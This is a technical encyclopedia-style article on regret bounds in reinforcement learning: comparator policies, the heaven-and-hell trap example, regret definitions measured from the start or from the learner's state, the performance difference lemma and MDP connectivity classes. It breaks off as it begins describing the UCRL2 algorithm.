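# Regret bounds relative to a comparator policy in reinforcement learning

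## Learning from one stream of experience, and why irreversible mistakes defeat it

Reinforcement learning is the study of algorithms that learn by trial and error how to act in an unknown environment. A regret bound is a guaranteed limit on how much reward such an algorithm can lose, over a stated number of steps, by not following some other policy, called the comparator policy (also "reference policy" or "benchmark"). The guarantee means little unless one knows which comparator it uses. When mistakes can be permanent, no learner can keep its regret small in every environment against the most obvious comparator, the best policy for the environment it actually faces. An example with two actions is enough to prove this.

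### Agents, environments and rewards

At each step, an agent takes an action, and its environment returns an observation and a reward, a number that measures how well the agent is doing. The history is the full list of actions, observations and rewards so far. A policy is a rule that assigns a probability to each possible action, given the history. An environment is a rule that assigns a probability to each possible observation and reward, given the history and the agent's action. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (Leike, 2016) uses these definitions, which put almost no limits on the environment because what happens next may depend on the entire history.

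Rewards lie between 0 and 1. This loses little generality, because stretching or shifting bounded rewards does not change which policies are best, and it keeps the arithmetic simple. Over T steps, an agent's total reward is at most T, and so is its regret.

Most of the literature studies a narrower kind of environment, the Markov decision process (MDP). In an MDP, the agent observes the state of the environment, and the next state and reward depend only on the current state and action. Murphy (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning*, presents this as two successive simplifying assumptions, first that the world has a hidden state that summarizes its past, and then that the agent can see that state. If the MDP is already known, the best policy can depend on the current state alone. A learner's actions must also depend on what it has found out so far. The simplest MDP is the multi-armed bandit, which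 has a single state and several levers, each with an unknown average payoff.

An agent can learn from repeated episodes or from a single unbroken run. In the episodic form, which Osband and Van Roy (2016) describe in *Posterior Sampling for Reinforcement Learning Without Episodes*, the environment resets after every H steps to a state drawn from a fixed starting distribution, and the agent keeps what it has learned. In a single run, the environment never resets, so the agent begins step 1,001 in whatever state its first 1,000 actions led to.

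When a run has no natural end, its total reward can grow without limit, so researchers commonly compare policies by discounted or average reward. Discounting gives each reward a weight that shrinks with time, usually γ to the power t for some γ below 1. The effective horizon is the number of future steps that carry almost all the remaining weight. With γ = 0.99, the next 459 steps carry 99% of it. The average-reward criterion uses the mean reward per step in the limit of an infinitely long run. Low rewards over any finite period don't affect this limit, so a policy that earns nothing for a million steps and 1 per step from then on has an average reward of 1.

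### Regret, and why its growth matters

Write π for the learner's policy and μ for the true environment. Leike's definition of regret over T steps is

R(T) = (highest expected total reward any policy can earn in μ over T steps) − (expected total reward of π in μ over T steps).

The policy in the first term may depend on μ, as if chosen by someone who knew the environment all along. It runs alone from step 1, on its own trajectory, so the definition compares the learner with it from the start. Rewards are not discounted. Osband and Van Roy use a similar definition, in which regret is the amount by which the learner's total reward falls short of T times the best long-run average reward. The two definitions agree in expectation in the example below.

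Regret can never exceed T, so the main question is how fast it grows. Regret is sublinear if it grows more slowly than T, which means the average regret per step goes to zero. For example, a good algorithm for a bandit with k levers has worst-case regret on the order of √(kT). Ignoring constants, that is about 3,200 for ten levers and a million steps, or roughly 0.003 per step. After a hundred million steps, the average regret per step is ten times smaller.

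Leike follows the usual convention in calling a class of problems learnable if some algorithm has a sublinear regret guarantee for it. The same algorithm must do well in every environment in the class, without knowing which one it is in. This requirement matters because every single environment has a policy with no regret, namely the best policy for that environment. An algorithm with linear regret can fairly be said not to have learned, since it keeps losing a fixed fraction of the available reward however long it runs.

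A policy with sublinear regret can keep making mistakes forever. Leike gives the example of a bandit with two levers, one worth 0 and the other worth 1, and a policy that pulls the worthless lever at steps 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on. After a million steps, it has pulled that lever 20 times and its regret is 20. The bad pulls never stop, but its average regret per step still approaches zero. The policy can recover from each bad pull because it loses one unit of reward and faces the same choice again at the next step.

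### Two environments, one first move

Now suppose the learner cannot start over. There are two actions, a and b, and two possible environments. In one, taking a at the first step brings a reward of 1 at every step, whatever the learner does afterwards, while taking b brings 0 forever. In the other, the rewards for a and b are swapped. The learner knows all of this except which environment it is in.

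The learner observes nothing before its first action, and its later actions have no effect. So only the probability p that it takes action a at step 1 matters, however sophisticated the learner is. This probability must be the same in both environments, because the learner has not yet seen anything that could tell them apart.

Where a is the right action, the best policy earns T and the learner earns pT on average, which leaves a regret of (1−p)T. Where b is right, the learner earns (1−p)T and its regret is pT. The two regrets always add up to T, so the larger of them is at least T/2. For T = 1,000:

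| Probability p of taking a | Regret where a is right | Regret where b is right |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1,000 |
| 0.9 | 100 | 900 |
| 0.5 | 500 | 500 |
| 0.1 | 900 | 100 |

A learner that flips a fair coin has a worst-case regret of exactly T/2, and no learner does better. Every learner therefore has linear regret in at least one of the two environments, so a class that contains both is not learnable.

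Leike credits the example to a 2005 book by Marcus Hutter, known for AIXI, a mathematical model of an agent meant to learn in any computable environment. Hutter had already used it in *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity* (2000), where he called it "Heaven&Hell". He was asking whether a universal agent could come close to the best possible reward in every environment, and the example shows that no single policy can. His argument assumes a learner that chooses deterministically, so in the wrong environment it loses all T rewards. If the learner randomises, the worst-case regret halves but is still linear in T. Osband and Van Roy call the example "Heaven and hell", and Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues call it "Heaven or Hell" in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025).

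Osband and Van Roy reach the same figure with a different argument. They model the problem as an MDP with three states, a start state and two states that the agent can never leave, and assume that the two actions are equally likely to be the good one. The expected regret is then half of (1−p)T plus half of pT, which is T/2 for every p. So a learner with accurate beliefs about the odds and unlimited computing power does no better than one that always takes action a.

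This happens because the learner can't undo its first action. The first reward reveals which environment it is in, but by then the knowledge is useless. *On the Capability Separation Between World-Model Policy Learning and Imitated World-Action Models* (2026) gives a related problem for learners that only watch somebody else act. One action always pays 1/2. The other, which the demonstrator never takes, pays 1 in one environment and 0 in the other. A learner that takes the untried action with probability p has regret (1−p)/2 in the first environment and p/2 in the second, so its worst-case regret is at least 1/4, by the same algebra as before. But here a single try reveals what the untried action pays and does no lasting harm. If the choice is repeated at every step, a learner that starts with the untried action loses at most 1/2 in total, over any number of steps.

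The result is different when the same payoffs are permanent. Suppose the safe action pays 1/2 and changes nothing, while the untried action leads permanently to either 1 per step or 0 per step. A learner that plays safe for k of T steps and then tries the other action loses k/2 in the good environment, where it should have switched immediately, and (T−k)/2 in the bad one, where it should never have switched. These losses add up to T/2 for every k, including k = T, so the larger is at least T/4. Choosing k at random does not help, because playing safe reveals nothing about which environment the learner is in. Worst-case regret therefore grows linearly with T even when a safe action is available. Plaut and colleagues make the general point that a learner cannot neglect an unexplored action, because it might lead to paradise, and cannot risk it, because it might lead to disaster.

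Hutter's *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (2007) notes that both environments are deterministic MDPs, about as simple as environments get, so the difficulty doesn't come from the problem's size or complexity. The same text gives a second example, in which exactly one of N possible outputs earns a reward of 1 and all others earn 0. A learner has to try them one after another, and with a million outputs it may fail 999,999 times. That is a very large number in practice, but it stays the same as T grows, so regret is sublinear and the problem counts as learnable, unlike the problem with two actions.

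The difference between them is a trap, a situation in which no later behaviour can recover the lost reward. Heaven in the example is as inescapable as hell, but it is not a trap because the agent forfeits no reward by being there. A trap can also be only slightly worse than the alternative. If the bad state gave a reward of 0.9 per step and the good one 1, the worst-case regret would still be at least 0.05T, which is linear. A hell that returned the agent to the start after 1,000 steps would not be a trap. The agent would lose 1,000 rewards once, and if it learned to avoid hell, its average loss would shrink towards zero.

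Irreversible mistakes defeat the learner whether reward is averaged or discounted. Average reward is unaffected by any finite loss, but it is still 1 in heaven and 0 in hell, and discounted reward, scaled to a maximum of 1, has the same gap. Resets do help. If a learner plays the two-environment problem in 100-step episodes for 10,000 steps in all, and flips a coin in the first episode, it loses 50 on average in that episode and nothing afterward. In one unbroken run of 10,000 steps, it loses 5,000 on average.

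### Two ways out

Hutter saw in 2000 that a theory of learning in this setting had to restrict the environments or lower the standard for the learner by changing the comparator. Most later results do one or the other, and some do both.

Restricting the environments means choosing a class that contains no pairs like this one. Hutter's first candidate was the class of passive environments, where the learner's output has no influence on what comes next. In sequence prediction, the standard case, a wrong guess loses one point and the sequence continues unchanged. For MDPs without resets, Osband and Van Roy point out that an algorithm can guarantee sublinear regret only under some assumption that connects the states, so that a learner in a bad state has a way back. Leike's recoverability assumption plays a similar role in environments that need not be Markov. Prior knowledge also restricts the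 class, since knowing beforehand which action is catastrophic rules out one of the two environments and makes the other trivial.

The objection to most of these restrictions is that they exclude the irreversible mistakes that make the problem hard. Plaut and colleagues make it most forcefully, using the example of a robotic vehicle, which cannot make up for a crash by driving well afterwards. A regret bound for environments in which every error is recoverable may be correct, but it does not guarantee the safety of the vehicle's passengers.

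One way to change the comparison is to replace the best policy with one that the learner has some hope of matching, such as the policy of a mentor it can ask what to do. In the two-environment problem, one question to a mentor who knows the answer brings the regret down to zero. Another way, which Hutter proposed in the same work of 2000, is to keep the best policy but start it from the history that the learner has actually produced. At each step, we ask whether an agent that knew the environment would now choose differently, and the learner succeeds if the share of steps with a wrong choice goes to zero. The wrong first action then counts as one error instead of T lost rewards. Hutter thought this fairer "in a sense", since one should not blame somebody too much for a single decision made with too little information.

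That seems right as a judgement of the learner, but it is a weak guarantee for anyone who has to live with the outcome. As Plaut and colleagues point out, once an agent has entered hell, all its actions are equally good, so it obtains "optimal" reward at every step from then on.

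## Choosing the comparator and the way it is compared

No learner can keep up with the best policy in both of the environments above, so there is reason to measure it against a different comparator. Researchers have other reasons too, some of which apply even when every mistake is reversible. They must also decide whether the comparator starts at the first step of the run or from the state the learner has reached. In environments with traps, this can matter as much as the choice of policy.

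### Weaker comparators

The best policy may be too complex for the learner to represent. *Simple Agent, Complex Environment* (Dong, Van Roy and Zhou, 2021) considers an agent that uses the World Wide Web through a computer terminal, where it observes pixels and acts through keystrokes and mouse movements. The Web is far more complex than the agent, which has limited memory and must compress its history into a small internal state. The best policy may depend on details that the agent has discarded, so it makes more sense to compare the agent with policies that act on the same internal state.

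A learner has to evaluate policies to choose between them, and Dong and colleagues point out that the best policy in a complex environment can also take impractically long, or forever, to evaluate. Their bounds depend instead on how long it takes to evaluate the policies in a chosen comparator class (its averaging time, discussed in a later section). As their agent gains experience, it can compete with policies that take longer to evaluate.

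The comparator can be a trusted policy that already exists. *Asking for Help Enables Safety Guarantees Without Sacrificing Effectiveness* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and Russell, 2025) measures its learner against a mentor, who need not be optimal. Its examples of such supervision are a doctor who oversees AI surgeons and a backup driver in an autonomous vehicle. A hospital may care more about doing no worse than its current surgeons than about approaching an unknown optimum.

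A learner's regret against the best policy is its regret against the comparator plus the comparator's own regret against the best policy. Suppose the best policy earns a reward of 1 per step and the comparator, a mentor, earns 0.8. After 10,000 steps, the mentor is 2,000 short of the best policy, so a learner with a regret of 100 against the mentor is 2,100 short.

### A comparator that sees the future

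Other researchers choose a comparator stronger than any policy the learner could run. Polatov and Sabag (2026), in *Regret-Optimal Control for Finite-State Systems*, study systems whose next state depends on the current state, the action and an outside disturbance, such as the day's demand at a warehouse. The designer knows how the system responds to each disturbance but not which disturbances will come. The comparator sees the next k disturbances before it acts, while the controller sees only past ones. Their regret is

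Regret = the largest value, over all disturbance sequences w, of [V(comparator, w) − V(controller, w)],

where V is total discounted reward. Both policies face the same sequence. The designer looks for the controller that makes this worst case as small as possible.

Nobody expects regret against a comparator with foresight to go to zero. The comparator is useful because it separates bad luck from bad control. Ordinary robust control prepares for the worst sequence, even if every policy does badly under it, and so can be too cautious under other sequences. A controller that minimises regret does not need to do well under a sequence where even the comparator does badly, but it does need to do well where foresight would have helped. If the comparator achieved the same return under every sequence, minimising regret would be the same as robust control.

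The method needs more computation than ordinary planning, because the controller has to track its own state, the comparator's state k steps earlier and the last k disturbances. In Polatov and Sabag's inventory problem, with 40 stock levels and 24 levels of demand, that makes 38,400 combinations for k = 1 and 921,600 for k = 2, against 40 states for a standard MDP method. They simulated demand that switches at random between a lower average and one three units higher, and obtained these discounted rewards (closer to zero is better):

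| Controller | Lower average 4 | Lower average 8 | Lower average 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robust | −57.5 | −51.4 | −72.2 |
| MDP policy designed for average demand 5 | −19.0 | −45.2 | −113.0 |
| Regret-optimal, k = 1 | −44.3 | −41.9 | −78.9 |
| Regret-optimal, k = 2 | −39.9 | −38.5 | −82.0 |

The regret-optimal controllers perform best only in the middle column. In the other columns a specialist does better, but the regret-optimal controllers never do as badly as the wrong specialist. These results come from one simulated warehouse, so they illustrate the idea but don't show how often it would work.

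The best policy for an unknown environment is a comparator that uses information the learner lacks. In the two-environment problem, it acts as if it knew in advance which action leads to heaven.

### Comparators the learner could copy

For a comparator class, the usual definition takes the largest regret against any member:

The regret R(T) against a class of policies is the maximum, over policies c in the class, of the expected total reward of c minus the learner's expected total reward.

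The maximum depends on the true environment, so the learner may not know which member it has to match. Murphy makes this explicit by giving the comparator access to the true MDP. He then takes the worst case over a set of possible MDPs, and a minimax optimal policy minimizes this worst case.

In the two-environment example, suppose the comparator is the policy "always a". A learner that also takes a at every step has zero regret in both environments, but in one of them both policies spend the whole run in hell. Zero regret against this comparator therefore doesn't guarantee high reward. The policy "always b" is just as easy to match.

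The learner can trivially match either of the two policies alone by copying it, but it can't copy both. If the comparator class contains both, one of them is the best policy in each environment, so the T/2 bound applies again, and the minimax optimal policy flips a fair coin.

A regret bound is interesting only when the learner can't run the comparator itself. The comparator may be the unknown best member of a class, or a mentor whose choices the learner sees only when it asks. It may also use information the learner lacks, as in Polatov and Sabag's work.

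### Where the comparator starts

Leike's definition of regret is a comparison from the start. To write it for an MDP and any comparator c, let s_t be the learner's state at step t and s′_t the state that c, running alone, would have reached by then. The regret is

R(T) = E[Σ r(s′_t, c(s′_t))] − E[Σ r(s_t, a_t)],

where a_t is the learner's action, r is the reward, E is the expected value and both sums run from t = 1 to T. Plaut and colleagues use this definition with a mentor as the comparator. Work on episodic problems also uses it, starting both policies from the same state in each episode.

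A comparison with the long-run average replaces the comparator's T-step reward with T times its average reward over an infinitely long run, λ_c:

R(T) = T × λ_c − E[Σ r(s_t, a_t)].

Dong and colleagues use this definition for arbitrary policies, and Osband and Van Roy use it for the best policy. The definition is convenient because λ_c is a single number. It gives nearly the same result as a comparison from the start when the comparator's average settles quickly.

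When a comparator takes a long time to reach high rewards, regret measured from the starting state can differ greatly from regret measured against the best long-run average. Liu and Su (2020), in *Regret Bounds for Discounted MDPs*, describe a learner that starts in a poor region, separated from a rich one by N states that each give a reward of −1. Suppose N is 1,000, and the reward per step is at most 1 in the poor region and at most 3 in the rich one. Over 500 steps, the learner can do no better than stay where it is and collect a total reward of 500, so its regret from the start is zero. Measured against the best long-run average of 3, the same optimal behaviour has a regret of 1,500 − 500 = 1,000. Crossing matches the total reward from staying only at step 2,000, after 1,000 steps at −1 and 1,000 steps at 3. Liu and Su conclude that a learner with little time should be more short-sighted,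 and they propose using a discount factor to set how much later rewards count in the comparison.

Their proposal is a comparison from the learner's state. Like Hutter's, it starts the best policy from wherever the learner is, but it adds up lost reward instead of counting wrong choices. Ji and Li (2023), in *Regret-Optimal Model-Free Reinforcement Learning for Discounted MDPs with Short Burn-In Time*, define it as

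R(T) = Σ [V*(s_t) − V^{π_t}(s_t)],

where V*(s) is the best possible discounted reward from state s, and V^{π_t}(s) is the discounted reward from s if the learner's current policy π_t stayed in use forever.

With a discount factor of 0.99, heaven is worth 1 + 0.99 + 0.99² + … = 100. A learner that goes to hell at step 1 gets 0, so that step adds 100 to its regret. From step 2 on, both the best possible value and the learner's value are 0, so the regret stops growing, however long the run lasts. Liu and Su instead multiply V* by 1 − 0.99 and subtract the rewards the learner receives, which reduces the total regret to 1.

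| Way of comparing | Regret after 1,000 steps | Regret after 1,000,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| From the start | 1,000 | 1,000,000 |
| With the comparator's long-run average | 1,000 | 1,000,000 |
| From the learner's state, as in Ji and Li | 100 | 100 |
| From the learner's state, as in Liu and Su | 1 | 1 |

When the comparator is evaluated from the learner's current state, a learner that enters hell at step 1 and spends a million steps there has sublinear regret. The first step lost all the value a discounted agent could have gained, but the later steps add no further loss, so the average loss per step becomes negligible.

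Ji and Li's definition has another odd consequence. In a bandit with levers that give rewards of 0 and 1, a policy that pulls the zero-reward lever at some step adds 100 to the regret, as much as being trapped forever, because the definition evaluates that policy as if the learner followed it forever. A variant compares V* with what the learner will actually earn as its policy changes. Under this variant, a single bad pull followed by good ones adds 1 at that step, while the trap still adds 100. *Infinite-Horizon Reinforcement Learning with Multinomial Logistic Function Approximation* (2024) uses this variant. Ji and Li expect it to give smaller values than their own definition, since a learner's policy tends to improve.

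The comparison from the learner's state is standard in work on discounted MDPs, and it is attractive because it allows regret bounds without assuming that the learner can get from one state to another. Ji and Li prove a bound that grows as √T in every MDP with finitely many states and actions. Their theorem therefore covers heaven and hell, but it doesn't contradict the T/2 result, because the quantity it bounds hardly changes when the learner falls into a trap.

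Related measures have the same weakness. The sample complexity of exploration counts the steps at which the learner's future reward falls more than some tolerance below the best possible from its current state, so entering a trap can count as a single bad step. Plaut and colleagues also place asymptotic optimality in this group, which requires the learner to eventually act almost as well as possible from whatever state it is in.

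Comparing from the learner's state does much less harm when the environment has no traps. Adelman, Keceli and Olivares Nadal (2024), in *Thompson Sampling for Infinite-Horizon Discounted Decision Processes*, call the loss from the current step onward "residual regret". They prove that it shrinks exponentially fast in expectation for Thompson sampling, which repeatedly draws a model from the learner's current beliefs and follows the best policy for that model. One of their assumptions rules out regions that the system can enter but never leave, so early mistakes still reduce reward but can't confine the learner to a bad part of the environment.

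The comparator's long-run average reward can also be measured from the learner's state. Liu and Su define average-reward regret using the best average obtainable from the state the learner currently occupies, which is zero in hell. Most authors assume a weakly communicating MDP, where the best average is the same from every state, so they don't need to choose between this version and the one that uses the initial state. With traps, regret can be T when measured against the best average from the initial state, but 1 when measured against the best average from the learner's current state.

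### Deviation regret

Bowling and Elelimy (2025), in *Rethinking the Foundations for Continual Reinforcement Learning*, defend comparing from the learner's situation. They consider agents that never stop learning, in a world too complex for any fixed policy to remain best. Such an agent never returns to an earlier situation, so nobody can restart it many times to estimate its expected total reward. They propose judging it on how well it adapts to the situations it meets.

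Their definition uses a deviation, a rule φ that replaces whatever policy the agent would have used with another one. The simplest kind always substitutes the same fixed policy. Deviation regret is

(1/T) Σ [discounted reward from step t on if the agent applied φ − discounted reward from step t on if it did not],

where each term starts from the agent's real history up to step t and looks a fixed number of steps ahead. If this average goes to zero for every deviation in some set, Bowling and Elelimy call the agent hindsight rational with respect to that set. The definition requires neither an MDP nor a way back to earlier states. It differs from policy regret, in which the comparator's own actions change what it later faces.

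Nobody can observe what would have happened under the deviation, but it can be estimated if the agent acts with enough randomness. The agent then sometimes does by chance what the deviation would have done, and giving those cases more weight produces an unbiased estimate.

They also concede that deviation regret can't rank agents. For example, suppose the first action leads either to hell, where the reward is always 0, or to a room with two levers, worth 0.9 and 1. One agent goes to hell. After 10,000 steps with a discount factor of 0.99, its deviation regret is about 100/10,000 = 0.01. Another agent enters the room and always pulls the 0.9 lever. It loses 0.1 per step, so its deviation regret is 0.1 × 100 = 10. The second agent's deviation regret is a thousand times higher, even though it earns 0.9 per step and the first earns nothing.

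Bowling and Elelimy recommend deviation regret for judging whether an agent is adapting well, and accept that comparisons between agents may still have to rely on total reward. Using the two measures this way is reasonable, as long as nobody takes low deviation regret to mean that the agent has done well.

### The performance difference lemma

The performance difference lemma breaks the gap in value between two policies into a sum over single decisions, and its proof takes only a few lines. *Policy Optimization Achieves Data-Dependent Regret Bounds in MDPs with Unknown Transitions* (Li, Tsuchiya and Yamanishi, 2026) credits the lemma to Kakade and Langford (2002).

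Consider an episode of H steps. Let V_h(s) be the reward the learner's policy expects to collect from step h to the end, starting in state s. Let Q_h(s, a) be the same quantity if the first action is a and the learner's policy makes every later choice. The lemma states that

(total reward of c) − (total reward of the learner) = Σ E_c[Q_h(s_h, a_h) − V_h(s_h)],

where the sum runs over h = 1 to H, and E_c averages over the states and actions that the comparator c goes through.

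To prove it, we sum the changes V_{h+1}(s_{h+1}) − V_h(s_h) along the comparator's path. The intermediate terms cancel and no reward remains after step H, so the sum is −V_1(s_1), which is minus the learner's total reward. If we add the comparator's reward r_h at each step, the sum becomes the comparator's total reward minus the learner's. Each term is now r_h + V_{h+1}(s_{h+1}) − V_h(s_h), and by the definition of Q its average is Q_h(s_h, a_h) − V_h(s_h).

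Swapping the two policies gives an equally exact version that follows the learner:

(total reward of c) − (total reward of the learner) = Σ E_learner[V^c_h(s_h) − Q^c_h(s_h, a_h)],

where V^c and Q^c assume that the comparator makes all later choices. So even regret from the start is a sum over the learner's own states. If the learner goes to hell at step 1 of a T-step run, the first term is T − 0 = T and the rest are zero. Looking only at the learner's states is therefore not what makes a trap cheap. A trap is cheap under discounting because the comparison values each decision over about 100 future steps instead of all the steps that remain.

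The version that follows the comparator can give a bound against every policy at once. Suppose the learner plays K episodes and may change its policy after each one. Let q_h(s) be the probability that the comparator is in state s at step h. This probability is the same in every episode, so

total regret against c = Σ_h Σ_s q_h(s) × [Σ_k (Q_h(s, c(s)) − V_h(s)) in episode k].

The part in square brackets is the regret of a small bandit problem in state s, where the reward for each action is its Q-value and the comparator always picks c(s). Suppose the learner runs a separate bandit algorithm for each state and step, each with regret at most B against every fixed action, however the Q-values change. The probabilities q_h(s) add up to 1 over the states at each step, so the total regret is at most H × B. Since none of the algorithms uses c, the bound holds for every comparator.

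If the learner could see the Q-values, Hedge, a standard method that moves probability towards actions with high past Q-values, would give B = H√(K ln(A)/2) for A actions. With H = 10 steps, A = 4 actions and K = 1 million episodes, H × B is about 83,000, or 0.8% of the 10 million in available reward. If the episodes contain 20 different decision points, the bound holds for all of the roughly 1.1 trillion deterministic comparators.

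A real learner has to estimate the Q-values, which makes the bound worse. Li and colleagues estimate them without knowing how actions change the state, even when the losses may change from episode to episode. Their bound can shrink with the comparator's total loss, so it is tighter against better comparators. They also prove that any algorithm has some regret from learning how the states change, even if the losses stay fixed.

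The lemma holds in environments with traps, but the bound built on it is useful only when the agent faces the same decision many times. In a single unbroken run, K is 1 and H is T, so with two actions the Hedge bound is about 0.59T². This is worse than the trivial bound of T for any run longer than one step.

### Learning from logged data

A learner may have only a log of what another policy did, with no chance to try actions itself. The log can then support a guarantee only against policies that make choices like those in it.

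The coverage coefficient C measures how well the log represents a comparator. Each state and action has a ratio, which is the comparator's frequency of taking that action in that state divided by the frequency in the log. C is the largest of these ratios. It is 1 if the comparator produced the log. A value of 1,000 means that some choice is 1,000 times as common under the comparator as in the log, and C is infinite if the comparator does something the log never records.

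Suppose n logged steps give estimates with a mean squared error of about 1/n, averaged over the log. Under the comparator, each error has at most C times the weight it has in the log, so the mean squared error is at most C/n and the typical error is at most √(C/n). With 100,000 logged steps, this bound on the typical error is 0.01 for C = 10 and 0.1 for C = 1,000. Reducing the second bound to 0.01 would require 10 million logged steps.

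A cautious learner can turn this into a guarantee by estimating each policy's value, subtracting that estimate's error bound and picking the policy with the highest result. If every estimate is within its error bound, the chosen policy is worth at least its own reduced estimate. That reduced estimate is at least as high as the comparator's, which is at most twice the comparator's error bound below the comparator's true value. The learner's regret against any comparator is therefore at most twice that comparator's error bound, even if the data cover other policies poorly.

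A comparator with a lower value can therefore give a higher guarantee for the learner. Suppose one policy has a value of 0.80 per step and C = 10, while another has a value of 0.85 and C = 1,000. With 100,000 logged steps, the bound guarantees the learner at least 0.80 − 0.02 = 0.78 per step using the first policy as comparator, and 0.85 − 0.20 = 0.65 using the second.

Knowledge of the environment can make up for missing coverage. In the two-environment problem, a single record of either action is enough, because the learner knows that the other action has the opposite result. But if the learner lacks such knowledge and the demonstrator never takes one of the actions, C is infinite for any policy that takes it, and more records of the other action would not change that.

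## Ergodicity, connectivity and the price of a mistake in Markov decision processes

A learner can recover from a mistake if it can always get back to the state it was in. In an MDP, the transition probabilities determine whether it can, and researchers classify MDPs by which states an agent can reach from which others. The time it takes to get back is a factor in the regret bounds, so the bounds weaken as that time grows. In the two-environment problem, the time is infinite and the bounds are useless.

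### Five classes of MDP

The classification is based on stationary policies, which choose actions from the current state alone. In an MDP with finitely many states, an agent that follows a stationary policy eventually enters a set of states called a recurrent class. It never leaves this set and keeps revisiting every state in it. All other states are transient under that policy, meaning that the agent eventually stops visiting them. The conditions below follow *Policy Gradient Algorithms in Average-Reward Multichain MDPs* (Lee and Ryu, 2026), except for the communicating class, which *Near-optimal Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning* (Jaksch, Ortner and Auer, 2010) uses for its main results.

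| Class | Condition | Small example |
|---|---|---|
| Ergodic | Every policy keeps returning to every state | Two rooms; one action changes rooms with probability 0.1, the other with probability 0.5 |
| Unichain | Every policy has exactly one recurrent class | Room A always leads to room B, which has no exit |
| Communicating | For any two states, some policy leads from the first to the second | Two rooms, each with an action "stay" and an action "switch" |
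| Weakly communicating | Some set of states is communicating, and every policy leaves all other states for good | The same two rooms, plus an entrance hall that the agent can't re-enter |
| Multichain | None | A start state with one action that leads to heaven and one that leads to hell |

Every ergodic MDP is both unichain and communicating, and every unichain or communicating MDP is weakly communicating. Lee and Ryu use "multichain" for all finite MDPs, so that class contains the rest. The unichain and communicating classes overlap, but neither contains the other. In the unichain example, the agent can't go back to room A, so the MDP isn't communicating. In the communicating example, a policy that always stays has two recurrent classes, one for each room, so the MDP isn't unichain.

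In an ergodic MDP, every policy keeps visiting every state, so a learner explores even without trying to. In a communicating MDP, a learner can avoid a state forever, but some policy will take it there from any other state. In a weakly communicating MDP, a learner may have to leave some states for good, but the best long-run average reward is still the same from every state.

Stronger conditions tend to permit stronger guarantees. *Learning Weakly Communicating Average-Reward CMDPs* (Yu, Baek and Lee, 2026) describes this for constrained MDPs, in which the agent must also keep a second long-run average, such as a safety score, above a threshold. For finite constrained MDPs, the paper cites efficient algorithms with regret of order √T under ergodicity and T^(2/3) in the weakly communicating case. Over a million steps, these are 1,000 and 10,000, ignoring constants. An algorithm too slow to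 run in practice also achieves √T in the weakly communicating case, so part of the difference comes from requiring the algorithm to be efficient.

The planning problem changes between classes of MDP. A standard planner chooses what fraction of the time to spend on each action in each state, subject to the rule that the agent must enter each state as often as it leaves it. With two rooms and the actions "stay" and "switch", the plan "stay in A half the time and stay in B the other half" obeys this rule. No stationary policy can follow this plan exactly, since the agent has to switch to move between rooms, but a policy that switches rarely enough can come arbitrarily close. If we remove the "switch" actions, the plan still obeys the rule, but an agent that starts in A can never reach B. Yu and colleagues prove that the planner finds the correct best value in weakly communicating MDPs, but warn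 that their argument may fail in multichain ones.

### Ergodic rewards

The word "ergodic" has a different meaning when applied to reward processes. Baumann, Noorani and colleagues (2026), in *Ergodicity in reinforcement learning*, call a reward process ergodic if the average reward at a given step over many separate runs equals the average over time in one endless run. This definition concerns the rewards under a single policy, while the ergodicity of an MDP concerns its transitions under every policy.

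In the heaven-and-hell example, an agent that always takes the action leading to heaven earns 1 at every step of every run, so its reward process is ergodic although the MDP is not. If the agent flips a coin at the start, the average reward over many runs is 0.5 at every step, but each single run averages either 0 or 1. Similarly, the worst-case regret of T/2 in the two-environment problem is an average over runs in which the coin-flipping learner has regret of either 0 or T.

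An ergodic MDP doesn't quite guarantee an ergodic reward process either. The first few rewards may depend on where the agent starts, so the two averages may agree only in the limit. Baumann and colleagues prove that they do so when the policy has one recurrent class and doesn't cycle through its states at fixed intervals.

Their example of a failure is a gambler who starts with 100 units and bets everything on each toss of a fair coin, gaining 50% on heads and losing 40% on tails. The average wealth grows by 5% per toss, to about 13,000 units after 100 tosses, but a gambler who gets the typical 50 heads and 50 tails has about half a unit left. The reward for each toss depends on all the previous tosses, so it isn't a function of the current state unless the state includes wealth, which has no upper limit. The theory of finite MDPs therefore doesn't cover this game.

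Baumann and colleagues also describe a delivery robot that can take a short route, worth 90 points per successful trip, or a safe one worth 80. On each trip along the short route, there is a 1% risk that somebody destroys the robot. The short route still has the higher average for a single trip, about 89 points. But a robot that always takes it completes 99 trips on average before it is destroyed, for a total of about 8,900 points, and a robot on the safe route passes that total on trip 112.

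### Diameter, span and mixing time

Three numbers describe how much an agent's position matters. Jaksch and colleagues introduced the diameter, which is

D = max over pairs of different states s, s′ of [min over policies of the expected number of steps from s to s′].

For each pair of states, we find the fastest policy for that trip, and D is the length of the slowest trip.

The span measures the same thing in reward. Let h(s), the bias of state s, be the total amount by which an optimal policy's rewards exceed its long-run average over an endless run started in s. The span is the largest bias minus the smallest. A span of 100 means that starting in the best state instead of the worst is worth 100 units of reward in total.

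Mixing time has several definitions. Jaksch and colleagues discuss one in which it is the number of steps an optimal policy needs before its average reward is within ε of the long-run value.

Suppose that in the two rooms each attempt to switch succeeds with probability 1/1,000. Then the rewards per step determine the span and the mixing time, but have no effect on the diameter:

| Reward in A and in B | Diameter | Span | Mixing time for ε = 0.01 |
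|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 100,000 |
| 0.5 and 0.6 | 1,000 | 100 | 10,000 |
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 1,000 | 0 | 1 |

With rewards between 0 and 1, the span is never larger than the diameter D, because an agent in the worst state can reach the best one in at most D steps on average and misses at most one unit of reward per step on the way. The mixing time has no fixed place in this order, since it can be D/ε, as in the first row, or a single step.

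A finite diameter D rules out traps. After any mistake, the agent can return to its previous state in at most D steps on average, so it needs to lose no more than about D in reward from a single mistake. An MDP without traps can still have an infinite diameter. The entrance hall in the table of classes makes the diameter infinite because the agent can't return to it, but the agent loses no reward by leaving.

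The diameter D also limits the difference between two ways of measuring regret. Jaksch and colleagues use T times the best long-run average reward as their benchmark, and they note that it differs from the highest expected total reward over the first T steps by at most the order of D. In a communicating MDP, the two benchmarks therefore give nearly the same regret once T is much larger than D.

### How UCRL2 works

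Jaksch and colleagues designed UCRL2 for communicating MDPs. The algorithm has a list of the states and actions, but no information about rewards, transition probabilities or the diameter. It divides the run into episodes, which here are only the periods between changes of plan. The environment never resets. Each episode has four steps:

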